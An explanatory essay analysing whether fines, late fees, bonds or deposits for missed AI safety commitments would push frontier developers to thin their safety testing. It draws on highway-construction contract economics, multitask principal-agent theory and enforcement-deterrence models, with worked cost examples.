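# Would Financial Penalties for Missed AI Safety Commitments Cause Corner Cutting?

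## AI safety commitments and the ways to attach money to them

An AI safety commitment is a developer's promise, to the public or under a law, to do specific safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have made many such promises since 2023. Most are voluntary, and a company that breaks one may lose some reputation but no money. Some people therefore propose that a developer who misses a commitment should pay a fine or forfeit a bond. The worry is that a developer facing a penalty for lateness will meet the deadline by doing the safety work badly.

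### What developers have promised

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and others joined later. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, leading developers without a published safety framework were to publish one before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies use different names for it (OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy), but the core is usually a rule that if tests show a model can do some dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies had published a framework and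 that six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had signed a promise to publish one but had not done so. The promise was voluntary, so those six owed no money for breaking it.

Four developers also promised, at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, to let outsiders test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In the United States, a presidential order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day window for the government to review new models. Officials cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

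Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months. The company also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) was aiming to publish a proposal on outside evaluators by 15 December, automate its investigations of attacks by 1 January 2027 and strengthen its security in all areas by 1 July 2027. It describes the roadmap goals as "not hard commitments" and says it will publicly grade its own progress.

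The newest dated commitments come from a White House accord on AI safety, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what the companies agreed then. By 31 December, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the companies set no date by which the auditors must finish.

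### Dates and conditions

Two different kinds of promise sit side by side in these documents, and money acts on them in opposite directions.

A dated commitment is a promise to deliver something by a set day, such as the pledge to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. A late fee gives the developer a reason to finish sooner, which it can do by starting earlier, adding staff or doing less.

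A conditional commitment is a promise not to take a step until some safety condition holds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) clearly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, and the nearest equivalent in version 3.4 is narrower. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In that case Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

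A promise like that has no deadline to miss. A fine for breaking it makes an early release more expensive, which encourages the developer to wait. But the developer can also escape the fine by declaring the condition met. Anthropic's current wording allows this in two ways, because the company itself judges both the strength of the argument and the size of its lead. The blogger Zvi made much the same complaint about the February rewrite in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objecting that the company promises a good argument and then decides what counts as one.

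A few promises have deadlines that start to run only once a condition is met. Anthropic, for example, undertakes to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those the company has already analysed in public. A daily charge from day 31 would speed up the writing, but it would also give the company a reason to delay the determination.

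### Five ways to attach money

Suppose a developer owes a safety report on 1 March and publishes it on 11 March, ten days late. The sums below are invented.

- A fine is a penalty that a regulator or court imposes for breaking a rule, and the money normally goes to the state. If a law required the report by 1 March, the regulator would have to establish the breach and then set an amount within the law's limits.
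- Liquidated damages are a sum that the parties to a contract fix in advance, often per day, for lateness or some other breach. If the developer had agreed on $50,000 a day with a government customer, it would owe $500,000, and the customer would not have to prove what the delay had cost.
- A bonus clause pays for early delivery, and a buyer who adds a matching daily charge for lateness has an incentive/disincentive clause. At $50,000 a day the developer would earn nothing for 11 March, whereas ten days early would have brought in $500,000.
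- A performance bond is a guarantee, usually from a third party called a surety, that pays the buyer if the contractor does not perform. A report that never appeared could trigger it, while a ten-day delay might well not.
- A forfeitable deposit is money that the developer hands over beforehand and gets back only if it keeps the promise. Here the developer would have lodged, say, $500,000 with an independent holder, who would keep some or all of it once 1 March had passed without a report.

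Only a fine can be imposed without the developer's consent. Liquidated damages, bonuses and performance bonds normally depend on a contract with a buyer, and a promise to the public has no buyer. Using them would require creating such a contract, for instance by writing safety deadlines into a government purchase of AI services. A deposit doesn't require a buyer, but whoever holds it must have the authority to keep the money.

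Whichever instrument applies, someone must also be able to tell whether the developer kept its promise.

### How precise the promises are

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI tried to measure what the twelve published frameworks commit each company to do. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. They scored every framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%. One researcher first scored three of the four areas, another first scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

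Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%, between the marks for barely acknowledging a criterion (10%) and partially addressing it (25%). A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 51%, which means much of the gap comes from practices that at least one competitor had already put in writing.

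These figures need some care because the benchmark is deliberately demanding for a young industry and rates documents, not conduct. The scores also mix precision with coverage, so a framework with one exact promise and nothing else would score very badly. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which it has since replaced.

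For penalties, the wording of the commitments matters more than the companies' total scores. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without tying them to anything measurable. Many promise to develop safeguards without specifying them.

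To fine a developer, an authority has to show what the developer promised and how its actions fell short. A company that says it "may consider" a pause does not break that commitment by carrying on. If a company promises to keep risk "acceptable", the authority must first establish what the word means, which the company would probably dispute. California already has this problem. Its law SB 53 allows fines on large developers for violating their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues say it is "legally unclear" what would count as a violation.

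A commitment can have an exact date and still be hard to check. Anthropic's security goal for July 2027 is to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, and the company has redacted parts of the public roadmap, so an outsider would struggle to tell on 2 July whether it had succeeded. Money is easiest to attach to promises that guarantee rather little. Anthropic's goal for 15 January 2027 is much easier to check, but it is also very hard to miss, because the company will publish either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to. The auditor deadline in the White House accord has a similar weakness, since anyone can verify that a company has hired an auditor but hardly anyone can verify how thorough the auditor is.

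That tendency has exceptions. Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the company finished in October 2026. Across 8 test questions and 3 generations of its filters against biological weapons misuse, the automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations. A commitment like this has a deadline, a measurable standard and some real safety content. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and a penalty would need someone else to check it.

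Fining companies for breaking their own written promises also gives them a reason to write weaker ones. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but answer that frameworks are supposed to provide this accountability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, puts more weight on candour and on balance prefers a company that is honest about its constraints to one that retains commitments it will not follow. The two views are compatible as long as promises are voluntary and breaking them carries no fine. Once there is a fine for each broken promise, a developer can reduce what it might owe by promising less, unless a law sets the minimum content.

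### What counts as corner cutting

Corner cutting here means meeting the letter of a commitment while doing less or worse safety work than the commitment was meant to secure. People easily confuse it with other failures, and the earlier example of the report due on 1 March can help distinguish them.

If the developer publishes a thorough report on 11 March, it is late. If it publishes nothing, it is in open breach. For example, Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits, although xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results. If the developer moves the deadline to April, or relabels an old document as the report, purely to avoid the charge, it is gaming the commitment. If it publishes a report on 1 March with every expected heading but the tests behind it are thin, it is cutting corners.

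Thin testing is easy to do and hard to spot. A test for dangerous abilities reveals little unless testers try to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. The company thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models. It did not attribute the omission to haste, so this example illustrates thin testing but does not prove that a deadline caused it.

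The same review contains a small piece of evidence on deadlines. Anthropic had promised to repeat its evaluations every three months, and it finished the latest round three days late. It said the extra time produced better evaluations, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Anthropic was excusing its own lapse, so it is not a neutral source, but it was saying that a tight deadline would have lowered the quality of its tests even though no money depended on meeting it.

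It is sometimes less clear whether a developer is gaming a commitment or sensibly changing its plans. On 5 May 2026, ten days before the first phase of a security research project was due, Anthropic moved the date to 30 September. It said the same people would do more for safety by working on its broader security improvements. At the invented rate of $50,000 a day, the 138-day delay would have either cost the company $6.9 million or pulled staff back to work it had come to think less useful. But a late fee has no effect if a developer can move its own deadlines without paying. In October the company reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project, but admitted that it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original description. An arbiter holding a deposit would have had to decide whether the company had completed the project, made a reasonable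 substitution or cut a corner.

### Why construction and defence

AI safety promises are mostly voluntary, so the industry has little experience of tying money to safety deadlines. Highway agencies and defence ministries have charged contractors for lateness for decades, and in many cases someone also recorded how good the work was.

Anybody can see that a road has opened or that an aircraft has arrived. It takes much more effort to find out how well the contractor compacted the layers under the asphalt, or how many faults remain in the aircraft's software. Similarly, a safety report's publication date is public, but the effort behind its tests is mostly hidden. Contractors and AI developers can therefore both save time in places where the person enforcing the deadline is unlikely to look.

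The main difference is the buyer. A highway agency inspects the road and takes samples before deciding whether to accept it, and can demand repairs or withhold part of the payment if the work falls short. The late charge works alongside this separate quality check by an agency that wants a good road and controls the contractor's payment.

AI safety work mostly lacks such an inspector. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only in limited circumstances. About once a year, the company also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy, but this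 covers procedure and "not substantive outcomes". Other developers often have fewer checks, and Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies 0% for internal audit. The auditors due under the White House accord may come to act like inspectors, but the developers will hire them, and they will have no payment to withhold. Where road quality held up under late charges, the inspector may be the reason, and an AI developer facing the same charges would not have one.

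## How a firm responds to a penalty for lateness

A firm that is behind schedule and faces a daily charge can pay the charge, spend money to catch up, or skimp on the work. The economists Gregory Lewis and Patrick Bajari studied the choice between paying and catching up among American road builders. *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011) uses daily site records from 466 highway contracts in Minnesota, and *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives* (Bajari and Lewis, 2009) uses more than 1,300 contracts from California. Both papers' models assume that the contractor does not skimp, so a theory of skimping has to come from other work.

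### What it costs to save a day

In the Minnesota model, the state pays the contractor its bid price, allows a set number of working days, and deducts a fixed sum for each extra day. For a contract worth between $1 million and $2 million, the deduction was $1,250 a day until 2004.

The contractor hires a crew and equipment, and only then finds out how much work the job really needs. A delivery may fail to arrive, or the site may be worse than expected. By this stage the contractor can change only how many hours a day the crew works. Longer days mean overtime and night rates, so the hourly wage rises with the pace. A slow pace also costs money, because the contractor rents the equipment for longer. If the job takes d days, the contractor's total cost is:

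Hw + bH²/(dL) + rKd + c × (days late)

H is the hours of labour the job needs, w is the basic hourly wage, and b is the extra hourly pay for each hour added to the working day. L is the crew size, K is the amount of equipment, r is its daily rent, and c is the daily late charge.

The second term is the cost of speed. Because d is in the denominator, each day saved costs more than the one before. Cutting a job from 20 days to 19 adds about four times as much cost as cutting it from 40 to 39. Economists call a cost that rises this way convex. The contractor keeps speeding up as long as saving one more day costs less than the charge it avoids.

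Bajari and Lewis estimated how quickly the cost of saving time rises, using bids for California's A+B contracts, in which each bidder proposes its own number of days and the agency sets a price per day. Some districts set that price much higher than others for similar work. By comparing the bids, the economists estimated that the cost of saving one more day rises roughly with the cube of the days already saved, so doubling the daily price would persuade a contractor to save only about 27% more days. They explain that a contractor can save a little time by trimming slack in its schedule, but saving a lot means working at an inefficient scale. The estimate assumes that districts did not set higher prices where speeding up was unusually hard or easy, which the economists think is reasonable but could not prove.

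If safety testing has a similar cost curve, a small late fee would lead the developer to finish slightly sooner at little cost. A large fee would push the developer to save more days, but saving those days honestly would be very expensive, so skimping on the tests would become attractive.

### Why firms finish exactly on the deadline

Suppose three contractors can each finish on the deadline or take one more day and pay a late charge of $1,250. The extra day would save $200 in overtime for the first contractor, $600 for the second and $1,100 for the third. All three finish on the deadline, even though speed costs the third over five times as much as the first. Running over would cost each of them more than it saved, and finishing early would add overtime without avoiding any charge. A fourth contractor, who would save $2,000 by taking the extra day, finishes late.

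Lewis and Bajari compare this arrangement to a quota. As they predicted, completions in the Minnesota records cluster at the deadline, with 11% of contracts finished exactly on it, 55% early and 34% late. The on-time contracts had higher penalties relative to their length than the others, and their crews worked longer days. The economists estimated that doubling the penalty on an average contract would reduce the chance of lateness by around 20%. However, they had no experiment to confirm that the penalties caused the difference, and site engineers often waived the penalties.

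A charge on every day from the start of the job works more like a tax. Highway agencies call one version lane rental, because the contractor pays for each day it keeps a lane closed. Every day saved is worth the same amount, so a contractor who can speed up cheaply finishes well ahead of one who can't. If the rent equals the cost of the delay to drivers, the contractor treats that cost as its own when deciding how fast to work. Lewis and Bajari estimated that Minnesota's deadlines and penalties produced a net benefit of about $26,000 on an average $1.2 million contract, compared with no time incentive. They estimated that a daily rent set at only a tenth of drivers' costs would have produced about $267,000, but this figure is an extrapolation, because no contractor in their sample earned anything by finishing early.

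An A+B contract also works like a tax, although it has a deadline. Each extra day in a bid makes the bid less competitive, so the contractor has to lower its price to compensate. The late charge has to be at least as high as the price per day used in the bidding, or contractors can gain by bidding too few days. In some of California's first A+B contracts the charge was lower, and contractors bid a single day, won credit for speed they never intended to deliver, and paid the charge.

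Under a dated safety commitment, publishing a report exactly on the due date is weak evidence of how much strain a developer was under, because developers that finish easily and those that struggle both publish then. A developer that has met its deadline gains nothing more by thinning its tests, whereas a charge for every day taken would reward it for each further day it cut from them. So although a daily charge is the better design for roadwork that an inspector checks, it could be more dangerous than a deadline for safety tests that nobody checks.

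### When speed competes with quality

Lewis and Bajari say that their Minnesota model assumes time incentives don't affect quality. They describe the worry that a contractor might save time by doing worse work as a version of a well-known problem in economics that Holmstrom and Milgrom set out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991).

Holmstrom and Milgrom ask why contracts for home renovations rarely reward finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings commonly do. Builders often finish renovations late, and the delay can be miserable for the owner. They argue that commercial work is more standardised, so the buyer can specify the quality and check it. A homeowner mostly can't, and a reward for speed would draw the builder's attention away from whatever the homeowner can't measure. They acknowledge that the difference might instead arise because homeowners keep changing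 the design, which would undermine any deadline.

In their model the builder divides its attention between timeliness, which the owner can measure, and things like care over details, which the owner cannot. The owner pays a fixed sum plus a reward for measured timeliness. The model also assumes that:

- the builder finds an hour spent on one task exactly as costly as an hour spent on the other;
- the job is worthless to the owner if the builder pays no attention to detail;
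- the builder is willing to do a certain amount of work without any extra reward.

Under these assumptions, even a tiny reward for speed makes the job worthless, because the builder puts all its attention into the only thing that earns extra pay. Without that reward, the builder doesn't mind how it divides its attention and will do what the owner wants. The best contract is therefore a fixed price with no incentive for speed.

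That result is so stark because the two tasks are perfect substitutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive a more general rule, in which the best reward for the measured task is proportional to:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the buyer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose an extra hour spent on speed displaces half an hour of careful work, and an hour of careful work is worth three times as much as an hour spent on speed. If B₁ is set to 1, then B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂ = 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, and any reward for speed does harm.

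Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend weak incentives on a measured task when the buyer also highly values a task it cannot measure, and rewarding the first would draw much of the worker's time away from the second. If the two tasks help each other, the incentives should be stronger. Safety testing could fit either case. A team with two weeks left can't both finish early and spend those two weeks trying harder to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. But a developer that automates its tests to meet a deadline may get faster and more thorough results.

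Dropping the late fee protects quality only if the developer will do some careful testing unprompted, because it wants to or at least doesn't mind. If it has no interest in thorough testing, it will produce a thin report with or without the fee, and without the fee the report may also be late.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss remedies other than weak incentives. A buyer can restrict the other things a worker does, or give the easily measured tasks to one person and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. They warn that splitting the tasks may be impossible when a worker can always trade care for speed. A developer would have this problem if it made one team responsible for meeting the deadline and another for the depth of the tests, because both depend on how long the same tests run.

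### The engineer and the bond

Lewis and Bajari reply that shirking is less of a concern on highways, because a project engineer checks the work and the state can enforce penalties for poor quality against the bond the contractor posted at the start. In their California paper, they also assume that engineers monitor the work successfully and that bonds limit the temptation to shirk. They found no significant rise there in deductions for poor work.

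This reply is consistent with the multitask argument. Once an engineer can measure quality, the buyer can penalise bad work directly and has less reason to limit rewards for speed. But a bond only pays for defects that somebody finds and proves, so the protection against bad work depends mostly on the engineer's inspections. Lewis and Bajari accept that stronger time incentives increase the need for monitoring, although they thought the modest changes they simulated were unlikely to require more staff.

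I would expect the same to hold for AI developers: the stronger the late fee, the better the checking has to be.

### How much checking a late fee needs

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) describes a basic economic model in which a firm breaks a rule if it would gain more than the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In this model, a 10% chance of a $50 million fine counts the same as a certain charge of $5 million.

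A hypothetical developer promised a safety report in 60 days and then finds that full testing takes 70. It can save x days by adding staff and computing power, at a cost of 0.2x² million dollars. It can also deliver a thin report on day 60, which avoids the late fee but risks a $50 million fine if someone discovers how little testing it did. For simplicity, the example assumes that the thin report costs nothing extra to produce.

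If the late fee is $0.3 million a day, the honest developer speeds up until saving another day would cost more than the fee. This saves three-quarters of a day and costs about $0.1 million. The developer then pays about $2.8 million in fees for the remaining 9.25 days, which brings the total to about $2.9 million. Honest work is therefore cheaper than the thin report, which has an expected cost of $5 million.

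At $1 million a day, the honest developer spends $1.25 million to finish 2.5 days sooner and pays $7.5 million in fees, for a total of $8.75 million. The thin report's expected cost is still $5 million, so it is now cheaper. The higher fee speeds up the honest report by less than two days and gives the developer a reason not to write it. If the chance of detection rises to 30%, the thin report's expected cost rises to $15 million and the honest report is cheaper again.

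| Late fee per day | Chance of detection | Cost of honest work | Expected cost of thin report | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3m | 10% | $2.9m | $5m | Honest work |
| $1m | 10% | $8.75m | $5m | Thin report |
| $1m | 30% | $8.75m | $15m | Honest work |

With a 10% chance of detection, the developer switches to the thin report once the late fee passes about $0.54 million a day. With a 30% chance, it switches at $2 million a day. Above a 40% chance, it never switches, however high the late fee, because it can save all ten days honestly for $20 million, which is less than the expected fine. This last result assumes that money can buy the time. If some tests can't go any faster, a high enough late fee will always make the thin report cheaper.

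In this example, the cost of saving days rises less steeply than Bajari and Lewis estimated. Their California estimate roughly implies that the cost rises with the fourth power of the days saved. If the example used that curve and saving all ten days still cost $20 million, honest work would cost about $2.2 million at the lower late fee and $6.25 million at the higher one. The cheaper choice would be the same in every row of the table.

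A real developer might fear exposure more than these calculations assume, since a scandal could drive away customers and staff. But the calculations also assume that whoever examines a report judges it correctly, and thinness is a matter of judgement. Polinsky and Shavell show that letting off the guilty and punishing the innocent both weaken deterrence. Suppose an authority examines 30% of reports and, of those it examines, mistakenly passes a fifth of the thin ones and condemns a tenth of the thorough ones. Writing a thin report then adds $10.5 million to the expected fine, instead of $15 million. At a late fee of $1 million a day, honest work is still cheaper, but by a much smaller margin.

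### Making the lesser offence cheaper

A late but thorough report is usually a smaller offence than a thin one delivered on time, so a penalty scheme should give a developer that is going to commit one of the two a reason to choose lateness. Enforcement theorists call this marginal deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a kidnapper deciding whether also to kill the victim. They show that when the penalty for the graver act is too weak, it can make sense to set the expected penalty for the lesser act below the harm it does, so that some offenders choose the lesser one. By that reasoning, as long as thin reports are likely to go unpunished, a late fee should be lower than the harm the delay does to the public.

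Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, conclude that some very minor offences should be legal. A grace period of a few days would be one way to apply that to safety reports.

The fit is imperfect, though, because a late report is far easier to catch than a thin one. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) makes clear that the case for steeper grading of penalties assumes an equal chance of catching each offence. If the authorities can direct their effort at one offence or another, the best penalties are equal. The exact schedule of fees is therefore less certain than the comparison of expected costs, which doesn't assume equal chances of detection. An authority can make thin reports less attractive relative to late ones by lowering the late fee or by catching more thin reports, but only the second also deters a developer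 that was never going to test properly.

### When waiting costs revenue

With a conditional commitment, the pressure to hurry comes from the sales that the developer loses while it waits, not from a late fee.

Those sales can be large. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) says Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, or roughly $220 million a day. *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $180 million a day. Delaying a new model puts only part of this at risk, because customers keep paying for the existing ones. If the new model would raise revenue by 1%, each day of delay would lose the company about $2 million in revenue. The lost profit would be smaller, because the developer saves the cost of running the model, so $2 million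 is a rough illustration.

In the earlier example, full testing takes 70 days, but the developer could run thin tests, declare the condition met and release on day 60. With that figure, testing properly costs $15 million, made up of $5 million to save five days and $10 million in lost sales over the other five. If the false declaration carries a 10% chance of a $50 million fine, its expected cost is only $5 million. At a 30% chance the two options cost the same, whereas with a late fee of $1 million a day, a 30% chance made proper testing clearly cheaper.

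The regulator sets the late fee on a dated commitment and can lower it if checking is poor. Because it can't reduce what a firm gains from releasing early, it can make waiting cheaper only by raising the fine or the chance of detection.

The fine must also apply to the right act. If the developer released the model on day 60 and admitted that the tests were unfinished, it would be certain to face a $50 million fine, which is far more than the $15 million cost of waiting. But the same fine fails to stop the developer from claiming that it has finished the tests. Raising the penalty only for open breach would change nothing in this case, because the developer was already planning to make that claim.

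Suppose now that the new model would raise revenue by 5%, about $11 million a day, and that the tests can't go any faster. Waiting ten days would cost the firm $110 million in revenue, so a $50 million fine wouldn't be enough to make it wait, even if detection were certain.

Competition can add to the losses from waiting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models a race between developers, cites earlier work by Armstrong and colleagues showing that the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives. In a race, the losses from waiting may not build up evenly. If a rival is about to launch on day 65, most of the loss could come from missing that date, and the developer would again have a deadline,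 this time set by its rival.

Commercial pressure can also favour safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models companies that build products on another firm's AI model and bear the cost when it misbehaves. Competition generally leads those companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The firm supplying the model may invest too little, because it doesn't capture the full benefit. The paper covers everyday failures such as toxic output or bad advice, not catastrophic risks. A developer who skimps on tests for everyday failures may therefore lose customers when the product goes wrong. That threat does much less to protect tests for rare catastrophic abilities, since a developer may skimp on them for years without consequence.

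## Construction quality on highway contracts with time penalties

Several researchers have used highway agencies' inspection records to compare roads built with and without financial incentives to finish on time. The records cover deductions for poor work, laboratory tests on asphalt, and the condition of the roads some years later. Most of the comparisons show little or no loss of quality, but nearly all of them are small, and a few results suggest that quality suffered.

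### How much pressure the contractors faced

Paying for speed can damage quality only if it changes how contractors work, and in California it clearly changed what they promised. Bajari and Lewis studied five state highway districts that regularly used A+B contracts, in which firms bid on time as well as price. The districts awarded 79 A+B contracts and 603 standard ones between 2003 and 2008. The winning A+B bidders promised to finish in about 60% of the days that the state's engineers had allowed, and nearly all of those whose contracts had ended by 2008 kept their promise. In the published version of their paper, Bajari and Lewis conclude that A+B contracts finished 30–40% faster than similar standard ones.

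The state reserved A+B contracts for big jobs where delay would affect drivers most, so the 79 contracts were about four times as large as the standard ones and were on busier roads. The economists therefore compared 66 A+B contracts with 95 standard ones of similar size and type. Winning bids were 7–11% higher on the A+B contracts, or roughly $1.2 million to $1.8 million each, while drivers saved time worth about $7 million per contract.

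The higher price also matters for quality. Bajari and Lewis estimate that speeding up cost the contractor only about $474,000 per A+B contract, so the typical winner could afford to finish faster without cutting corners. An AI developer that owes a late fee under a law gets no higher price in return.

Contractors can finish far ahead of schedule without cutting corners. After an explosion destroyed a highway ramp near San Francisco, a contractor repaired it in 17 days when the state had estimated 50. The contractor's owner credited 12-hour shifts, a steel fabricator who made the girders quickly, and a plan that let crews start before all the materials had arrived. *Evaluation of Current Incentive/Disincentive Procedures in Construction* (Rister and Wang, 2004) describes a Houston contractor who finished part of a transitway in 269 working days instead of 975 and earned the full bonus of $450,000.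 The contractor said that only about $100,000 of this was profit, because the rest was spent on speeding up the work.

However, a contractor who needs barely a quarter of the time allowed probably had a very generous deadline. Rister and Wang also summarise David Arditi's study of Illinois contracts from 1989 to 1993. All 28 projects with time incentives finished early, and 79% of them earned the maximum bonus. But 41% of the 29 projects without incentives also finished early, so at least some Illinois deadlines were easy to beat. In California, some state engineers worried that larger incentives would make contractors "genuinely accelerate construction", when until then they had mostly been trimming slack from their schedules.

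A contractor who can meet a deadline by trimming slack from the schedule has no reason to skimp on quality. Where contractors met deadlines this way, steady quality is weak evidence of what they would do under a very tight deadline.

The financial incentives in these studies were also mostly bonuses. From 1999 to 2002, Kentucky paid about $10.9 million for early completion on 32 projects and collected $21,500 for lateness. A bonus and a late charge of the same daily amount make a saved day worth the same to the contractor, so the pressure to hurry is similar. But a contractor who misses a bonus still gets the contract price, while one facing a large penalty could lose money on the job and might take more risks to avoid that.

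### Money withheld for poor work

State agencies deduct money from a contractor's payment for breaches of contract, such as finishing late or failing to meet the specification. Bajari and Lewis used these deductions to look for signs of worse work on the California contracts. They had final payment records for only 87 of the 161 contracts in their matched groups, 47 standard and 40 A+B, because the others had not finished in time to be included. Among these 87, the late charge averaged about $12,000 a day for A+B contracts and $7,000 for standard ones.

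Deductions averaged $35,308 on the A+B contracts and $4,635 on the standard ones, but a few contracts with very large deductions pulled up the A+B average. After the economists adjusted for contract size, length, traffic, type of work and other factors, the gap shrank to about $19,000, with a standard error of about $22,000. The data are therefore consistent with anything from $23,000 less in deductions under A+B to $62,000 more.

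Even the top of that range is under 0.4% of the matched A+B group's average winning bid of about $17 million. If poor work had been widespread and the state had charged for it, the gap would probably have been larger. But deductions cover only the problems the state noticed and chose to charge for, and a hidden defect may cost many times more.

The deductions also combine lateness with poor work. One of the 40 A+B contracts finished late, compared with none of the 47 standard ones. If that contract ran 30 days over, at a deduction of $12,000 a day, it would have added $9,000 to the average A+B deduction even with no defects. The comparison therefore can't show whether quality fell or by how much.

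*Time-Related Incentive and Disincentive Provisions in Highway Construction Contracts* (Fick, Cackler and colleagues, 2010), a national study, looked at quality more directly. It compared deductions and other payment adjustments for quality on 455 standard contracts and 22 with time incentives, all from one state's records for 2007. According to Bajari and Lewis, it found no statistically significant difference.

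A sample of 22 contracts with time incentives can reveal very little about construction quality. Suppose that one standard contract in ten has a quality deduction. If time incentives made no difference, researchers would expect about two deductions among the 22, and they would normally need at least six to call the difference significant. If time incentives doubled the true rate to one in five, researchers would detect the increase only about 27% of the time. They would detect a tripling about 70% of the time. These rates are invented, but any comparison with so few contracts has much the same weakness. Having 455 standard contracts hardly helps, because the precision depends mainly on the size of the smaller group.

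### Tests on the asphalt itself

Rister and Wang, engineers at the University of Kentucky, avoided some of these problems by examining the material. Their state's transportation department wanted to know whether contractors were sacrificing quality to earn time bonuses. They took 51 asphalt projects, 26 with time incentives and 25 without, and gathered thousands of test results on four properties:

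- asphalt content, the share of sticky binder in the mix;
- air voids, the small pockets of air in the compacted mix;
- voids in mineral aggregate, the space between the stones, which has to hold the binder and the air;
- density, which engineers measure on cores cut from the road.

Kentucky's specification sets a range for each property, and the contractor loses money if a measurement falls outside it. The table gives the share of samples that fell outside the range.

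| Property | With time incentives | Without time incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Asphalt content | 1.08% | 0.35% |
| Air voids | 10.86% | 9.69% |
| Voids in mineral aggregate | 12.05% | 12.10% |
| Density | 18.57% | 13.49% |

The two groups had practically the same results for air voids and the space between the stones. Their failure rates for asphalt content differed by a factor of three, but failures were rare: roughly 28 of 2,592 samples in one group and 4 of 1,135 in the other. One badly run project could account for the gap.

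The density results are the most worrying. Samples from projects with time incentives were over a third more likely to fall in the penalty range and less likely to earn a bonus (26% against 31%). The average densities were 93.07% and 93.17%, a difference Rister and Wang considered too small to matter much in practice. They wrote that nobody yet knew how the density results would affect the life of these pavements.

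Rushing would plausibly hurt density first, because density depends on how thoroughly a crew rolls the asphalt before it cools, and a crew in a hurry can save time by rolling less. The other three properties depend heavily on the recipe and the mixing plant. Rister and Wang did not test this explanation, and the projects may have differed in other ways.

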